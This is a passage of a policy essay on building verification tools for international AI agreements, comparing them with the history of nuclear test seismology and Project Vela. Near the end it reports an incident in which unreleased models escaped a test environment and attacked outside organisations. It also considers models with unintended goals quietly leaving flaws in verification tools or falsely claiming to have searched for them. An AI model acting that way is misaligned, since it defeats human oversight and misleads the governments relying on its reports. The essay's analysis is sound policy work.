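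The premise is therefore plausible if development continues unchecked, but governments have some influence over whether it comes true. An early agreement with weak verification could delay the systems long enough for better tools to be useful, provided governments kept investing in the tools after the immediate pressure eased.

### What one case can support

The pessimistic argument bases its estimate of a decade on a single case, which is very weak evidence of how long such work usually takes. If every verification science had the same chance of maturing in each year of work, and one took ten years, the 95 percent confidence interval for the average would run from under three years to almost 400. Real research does not follow such a simple rule, but no statistical method can reliably estimate an average from one example.

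Nuclear test monitoring is also a selective example, since people study it partly because it succeeded and left good records. The Biological Weapons Convention dates from the 1970s and still has no formal inspection system, so an estimate based on it would be much longer. Daley describes the comparison between AI and arms control as "methodological, not strategic", since some nuclear agreements relied on each side accepting that it was vulnerable to the other. A country that expected AI to give it a lasting lead might have no reason to accept limits, however good the verification tools were.

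The nuclear case shows that a verification science can go from one test explosion to a useful worldwide capability within about ten years, and that its best method may be one that experts barely considered at the start. Most of the nuclear forecasts were too pessimistic, but this is not good evidence that AI researchers are too, because those forecasts concerned natural signals that already existed and that nobody had learned to read. The main uncertainty for AI is whether equipment will withstand a state that is trying to defeat it, and the optimists of 1958 were wrong to leave out evasion.

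The nuclear forecasts are more useful as evidence of how large early errors can be. Competent people made estimates that were off by factors of three to ten or more, even when they had just received new data. That record is a good reason to widen Scher and Thiergart's range of one to five years for recomputation, but it provides no basis for moving the range earlier or later.

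## What speeds up the development of verification tools

When the United States raised its spending on seismology about 26-fold, useful results arrived within three years. The pessimistic argument about AI verification assumes that nobody can compress the remaining work into two or three years, and the seismology example is evidence against a strong version of that assumption. But money did not remove every delay in seismology, and AI verification faces some of the same delays.

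### What Project Vela bought

Before 1960, pure seismology in the United States received about $0.7 million a year in national support. In March 1959, the Berkner Panel recommended about $18 million a year (roughly $200 million in 2026 prices) for research and better instruments, plus $12 million a year for two years to set off underground explosions that researchers could study. Richards and Zavales report that the government spent the recommended amount on seismology.

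Project Vela began the same year under ARPA (now DARPA), the Defense Department's research agency. The programme included the worldwide standard network, the seven arrays for detecting Soviet tests and a series of chemical explosions. According to DARPA's *Vela*, the agency also developed satellites to watch for explosions above ground, ran workshops and funded research in other countries.

In October 1961, about two years after Vela began, six of the new stations recorded the first Soviet underground test. The following May, several recorded a French test in Algeria, which analysts put at 30 to 50 kilotons. By then researchers were also getting clearer signals from boreholes and had lowered their counts of Soviet earthquakes. Less encouragingly, they found that an explosion's signal was much stronger in some directions than in others. Overall, the results gave the US government enough confidence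 to propose two new draft treaties in August 1962.

### Which causes mattered

Vela brought several changes at once, so we can't measure how much each contributed to seismology's progress. The table lists six likely causes and their closest equivalents for AI.

| Cause | Seismology | AI verification in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money | About $18 million a year from around 1960 | Probably less than £15 million in total by August |
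| Shared instruments | About 125 stations recording in one format | A few small test sites |
| Open data | Records from the standard network, though some findings stayed unpublished for years | Many published methods and results, but little data from frontier training |
| Calibration | Chemical explosions of known size | Training runs that researchers stage themselves, all small |
| Real cases | Over 1,500 underground tests in three decades | No international agreement to check |
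| Other uses | Earthquake research and plate tectonics | Proving to customers which model they are using |

The timing suggests that money helped most with instruments, which improved within three years. The surface-wave method also needed explosions to study. Brune and colleagues compared 35 of them in 1963, which no amount of funding could have made possible in early 1959, when seismologists had useful signals from only three.

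Richards and Zavales find that the greatest improvements came after the 1963 treaty, when seismologists were monitoring real underground tests. The treaty did not cover those tests, but the US Joint Chiefs of Staff had made better monitoring one of their conditions for supporting it. The military also wanted to know what the Soviet Union was testing. Seismology therefore continued to receive funding after the negotiations for a complete ban had failed.

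Some of the work never ended. The Defense Department handed responsibility for it to the Energy Department in 1994. Jih (2024), in *Seismology in Support of Negotiation, Implementation, and Verification*, notes that a White House policy report still called regional calibration a national priority in 2019, sixty years after Vela began.

### Delays that money did not remove

Project Dribble, the decoupling study, stayed behind schedule even after its funding resumed. The United States first measured decoupling with a nuclear explosion in 1966, seven years after Latter proposed the idea.

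Distrust held up the nuclear explosions that the Berkner Panel had wanted for calibration. The Soviet Union objected that the United States might use them to develop weapons, a reasonable concern because the Defense Department planned to add equipment for studying weapons effects. In 1961 the Kennedy administration offered to seek a law letting Soviet experts examine the inside of the devices, but the two sides never agreed on safeguards, and the United States postponed the explosions indefinitely.

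More data did not always help the negotiators either. In 1959 Soviet delegates refused to consider recordings of the latest American tests because the seismometers were not the type agreed in Geneva. The Americans replied that their instruments had outperformed the agreed type in a study of small explosions. In July 1963 the US delegation in Moscow tried to arrange for its only seismologist, Frank Press, to meet Soviet colleagues, but was told they were all away or unavailable. The governments signed a treaty without settling the seismic questions.

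### What AI verification receives now

Tom Milton runs Amodo, the British firm testing network taps and recomputation. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* (August 2026), he estimated that the world had spent less than £15 million (about $20 million), and perhaps only £5 million to £10 million, on technical verification research meant for international agreements. Adjusted for inflation, the Berkner Panel's budget for a single year was about ten times £15 million.

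Milton counted about 15 full-time engineers and fewer than a dozen projects. The Institute for Progress (IFP) puts the field at "barely 50 people" by optimistic measures. Neither count is very reliable. Milton acknowledges a commercial interest in more funding, and IFP thanks Milton for comments on its report, so the two may share information. But even if the true numbers were several times higher, the field would still be small.

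Fields related to verification receive more funding. Britain's AI Security Institute has raised total support for its programme on alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend, to £27 million. *Funding opportunities*, from the British research agency ARIA, lists a £49.8 million programme on letting AI agents deal securely with one another in untrusted settings. These programmes may produce methods that inspectors could use, but neither is meant for checking compliance with a treaty.

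So little has been spent that a modest sum could have a large effect. Kimpson needed only 23.4 hours of recordings from one chip to test the current-sensing method against five kinds of evasion. Testing at a realistic scale costs much more. IFP estimates that one modern AI server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack can cost over $3 million, and an ideal cluster for developing prototypes might cost tens of millions.

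### What customers will pay for

Seismologists who monitored nuclear tests could share instruments and data with people who studied earthquakes. For AI verification, the nearest equivalent to this outside support is commercial demand for proof of which model produced an answer. A customer may pay for an expensive model and receive answers from a cheaper one, and the difference is hard to spot from the text. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) points out that customers often know little about the outside providers that run models for them.

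This demand has brought in researchers from several countries. *OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a paper on cryptographic proofs of inference, comes from Zhejiang University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Chinese company Ant Group and elsewhere. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026), on the same problem, comes from the company Lagrange Labs and universities in the United States and Hong Kong. If Chinese and American experts both understand a technique, their governments may find it easier to discuss.

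The proofs are also getting faster to produce. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms* described the best systems as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference, citing work from 2024. In November, Pogorelec reported an overhead of 70 to 95 times for FlashProve. The figures come from different models, so they measure progress only roughly, but the improvement is probably more than tenfold. Anthropic developed FlashProve with researchers from universities and from StarkWare and Succinct, two companies that build such proofs for blockchains. AI verification therefore benefited from years of spending on an unrelated product.

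Investors have also started to fund companies that build verification tools. Lucid Computing raised $13 million on November 4, 2026, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (2026). The 15-person company sells proof of where an AI model is running, for instance to customers whose data must stay in the European Union. It is still uncertain whether enough customers will pay for this.

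Export controls also create a market for verification tools. NVIDIA plans to verify the location of chips at AI cloud companies outside the United States, using software that covers 100,000 chips. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that the company has given no start date and that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. At that accuracy, the software could show that someone had smuggled a chip into another country, but often not which building it was in.

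Commercial demand mostly pays for the easier half of verification, which is checking what a provider ran for its customers. Few customers have any reason to ask what else the provider's chips were doing. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, sees growing interest in checking that chips run only permitted models, and warns against relying on this approach alone. That check could support a complete pause on training, but governments that wanted to permit some training within limits would need to verify the training itself, which is harder. Public money would do the most good funding tools for verifying training, since customers are unlikely to pay for them.

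### Proposals and what has begun

IFP argues that no organisation is responsible for making sure verification tools are ready when governments need them. It proposes a consortium led jointly by industry and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body. The table lists IFP's main proposals and two of Milton's, with any related work that has started.

| Proposal | Purpose | Related work under way |
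|---|---|---|
| AI Verification Consortium | Set goals and deadlines, and fund teams | None identified by IFP |
| Shared test sites | Let researchers build, attack and break prototypes on modern chips | Small sites run by Amodo and Lucid |
| Prizes | Reward solutions to well-defined problems, and successful cheating in mock agreements | Lucid and others are developing the mock-agreement contest |
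| Fully verifiable data centre | Show that the parts work together at a reasonable cost | Amodo's pilot on one rack |
| DARPA and National Science Foundation (NSF) programmes | Build complete prototypes and fund basic research | A $1.5 billion NSF initiative for many fields could pay for some of it |
| Verification team at AISI | Do research, award grants and attack other groups' tools | AISI has similar teams for other problems |
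| Joint trials by governments and companies | Test tools together before a treaty | Milton wants international trials in 2027 |

The work that has definitely started is therefore small and mostly private. IFP and Milton present the larger projects as recommendations. IFP names Project Vela as the model for the DARPA programme but does not propose a budget for the programme.

Prizes have worked for a related problem. An industry-funded competition called ZPrize paid out over $4 million for faster zero-knowledge cryptography, which FlashProve uses. IFP reports average speed-ups of 2.3 to 11.3 times, and up to 150 times in one category. A prize suits this problem because judges can measure speed much more easily than they can measure whether a tool would withstand a hostile government.

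IFP's more ambitious contest is meant to deal with that. Each team would receive a small cluster of chips and sign mock agreements with the others about how to use it. Teams would win prizes for breaking an agreement unnoticed or for proving that another team had broken one. IFP admits that contestants could not do everything a state would. They can't blackmail an employee or secretly alter a chip at the factory, for example, so expert judges would have to consider such attacks on paper.

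Milton's examples for the joint trials are the 1988 US–Soviet experiment and the mock weapons inspections that Britain held at its own sensitive sites in 1988 and 1990. The British inspections tested whether a site could prove compliance without revealing secrets. A government could run similar tests in its own data centres without waiting for a foreign partner.

### The case for preparing early

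Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, made the main argument for starting before governments agree on anything. Baker called a difficulty manageable if some nuclear verification system had faced one at least as great and still succeeded. The study then compared three obstacles to verifying large training runs with their nuclear equivalents:

- **Secrecy.** Companies would fear spying, but nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the superpowers even shared the locations of nuclear weapon bases.
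- **Cost.** By Baker's rough calculation, inspecting AI chips in data centres would cost about as much as inspecting civilian nuclear sites, or less.
- **Lack of precedent.** Strong nuclear systems grew out of weaker ones. Inspectors began with research reactors before covering all of a country's nuclear facilities, and the superpowers accepted inspections of medium-range missiles before long-range ones.

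Baker concluded that two preparations could make all three problems manageable. Researchers would have to develop secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing their owners' data. Governments would have to set up a limited verification system early, with legal powers they could expand quickly once they had the political will.

The nuclear record supports the second preparation, with one reservation. Baker found no known major failure by the strongest verification system of each type, but the weaker systems that came first did fail. International inspectors repeatedly missed undeclared nuclear facilities, and Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections. Governments responded by greatly strengthening the system, which they had time to do because Iraq had not finished. They might not have time to fix an early AI verification system if someone used a forbidden training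 run to gain a lasting lead.

Later work has changed the first preparation most. In 2023 Baker focused on security features built into chips. Two years later, Baker and colleagues doubted that such features would stop a determined state and recommended several independent layers, including sensors and taps that inspectors could add to existing data centres. Developing several layers requires more research, but governments could use the other layers without waiting for new chips.

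Baker's study also assumed that large training runs were the activity to control. Much of developers' progress has since come from reasoning models, and as compute requirements fall, any rule meant to control the same capabilities would have to cover smaller sites. The cost estimate may therefore be too low. However, Baker thought states were unlikely to accept costly checks while AI security was a low priority. It has since become a higher priority. In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop tools for pacing AI development.

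*Recent work on AI workload verification*, a LessWrong post by David (in Somerville) (2026), argues that a pause on training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, while working tools would let them turn back on. Better tools would thus make an agreement easier to join, which is a reason to prepare that has little to do with catching cheats. The author is not an expert, but IFP similarly holds that without these tools "pacing" could simply mean pausing.

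### AI as a research worker

In 1960, there were too few seismologists for the field to hire a thousand more. AI verification may be able to avoid a similar shortage of researchers if AI systems do much of the research.

AI systems are already very fast at work that a computer can check. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* presented the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. Claude wrote the proof in 11 days, largely on its own, and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. Mathematicians had started a project in 2024 to do the same over several years.

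Verification tools need formal proofs. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes how Dalal used Claude to check a new method for keeping data secret in cryptographic proofs. The method relied on 30 pages of arguments that no outside expert had reviewed. Claude's work provided strong evidence that the main theorems followed from their assumptions, though Dalal did not consider it a substitute for peer review. A proof also can't show that the assumptions hold in a real data centre. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* outlines a larger effort to build a free toolkit that fleets of AI agents could use to produce formally verified work.

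AI can also help with less clearly defined research. IFP cites an experiment in which Anthropic's models and two human researchers each spent five to seven days on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97 percent and the people by 23 percent. Two people are a very small comparison group, and the problem had a score that the models could optimize for.

Speed is of little use if people can't trust the work. IFP describes an incident in July 2026 in which unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked outside organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face. It warns that models with unintended goals could undermine planned safeguards if they helped to build their successors.

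A model with unintended goals might have a reason to leave flaws in tools for checking AI systems, though the incident does not show that AI models would do poor work on treaty verification.

How much harm an AI model could do by working poorly on verification tools depends on whether people can check its work. If the model writes an invalid proof, the checking software rejects it. If it finds a flaw in a power sensor, engineers can reproduce the flaw. But if it reports that it searched for flaws and found none, the sensor may be secure or the model may not have tried hard. Governments could then trust a weak tool because an AI system had supposedly tested it. For these searches, developers would still need human experts or several unrelated models.

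### Work that takes calendar time

Faster research shortens a project only where research is what holds it up. If the steps follow one another, the total time is

T = W + L / a

where L is the time that research and engineering would take without AI, a is how many times faster AI makes them, and W is the time for everything else. Suppose a tool needs 24 months of research and 12 months of waiting for equipment and decisions. AI that makes the research ten times faster cuts the total from 36 months to 14.4. Making it a hundred times faster saves only about two months more. These numbers are invented, but they show why the slow steps matter more as AI improves, and why governments would gain by starting them first.

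| Step | How much extra labour helps | What else sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Designing methods and proving them correct | A lot | Agreement on what the tool has to show |
| Writing software and analysing recordings | A lot | Access to recordings of realistic work |
| Building test clusters | Somewhat | Delivery of chips, space and electricity |
| Attacking the tools | Somewhat | Physical access, and attackers as skilled as a state's |
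| Replacing chips | Very little | About two years of manufacturing |
| Winning a rival's trust | Very little | Decisions by both governments |

AI systems could try thousands of attacks on a program at once. Attacks on hardware are slower, because someone has to open the equipment, tamper with it and see whether the seals or sensors reveal the damage. IFP and Milton both want government security agencies to take part, since few others have the skills, but these agencies may hesitate to reveal their best methods in a public trial.

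Chip replacement is the hardest limit to overcome, and the best way around it is to use equipment that fits existing data centres. For new chips, a government could save time by deciding early which features it wants, so that manufacturers include them in the next design instead of the one after.

Winning a rival's trust is the least predictable step in developing a verification tool. The Group of Scientific Experts prepared the nuclear monitoring network for twenty years, mostly with no treaty in sight. But experts can evidently organise a trial quickly once leaders want one. The first explosion in the 1988 joint experiment took place only eight months after Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to hold the experiment.

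IFP acknowledges that foreign governments may trust tools less if the US government helped develop them. Ideally several governments would take part or at least watch, but IFP thinks starting quickly probably matters more. Putting speed first is sensible for basic research, which both sides can check later, but riskier for the equipment itself. Chinese engineers would have good reason to distrust a finished American device inside their data centres and might insist on repeating years of tests. IFP also suggests that the United States use its AI talks with China, planned for September 2026, to start discussing which tools each side would accept. Even a short list of unacceptable designs could keep engineers from spending a year on a device that China would never install.
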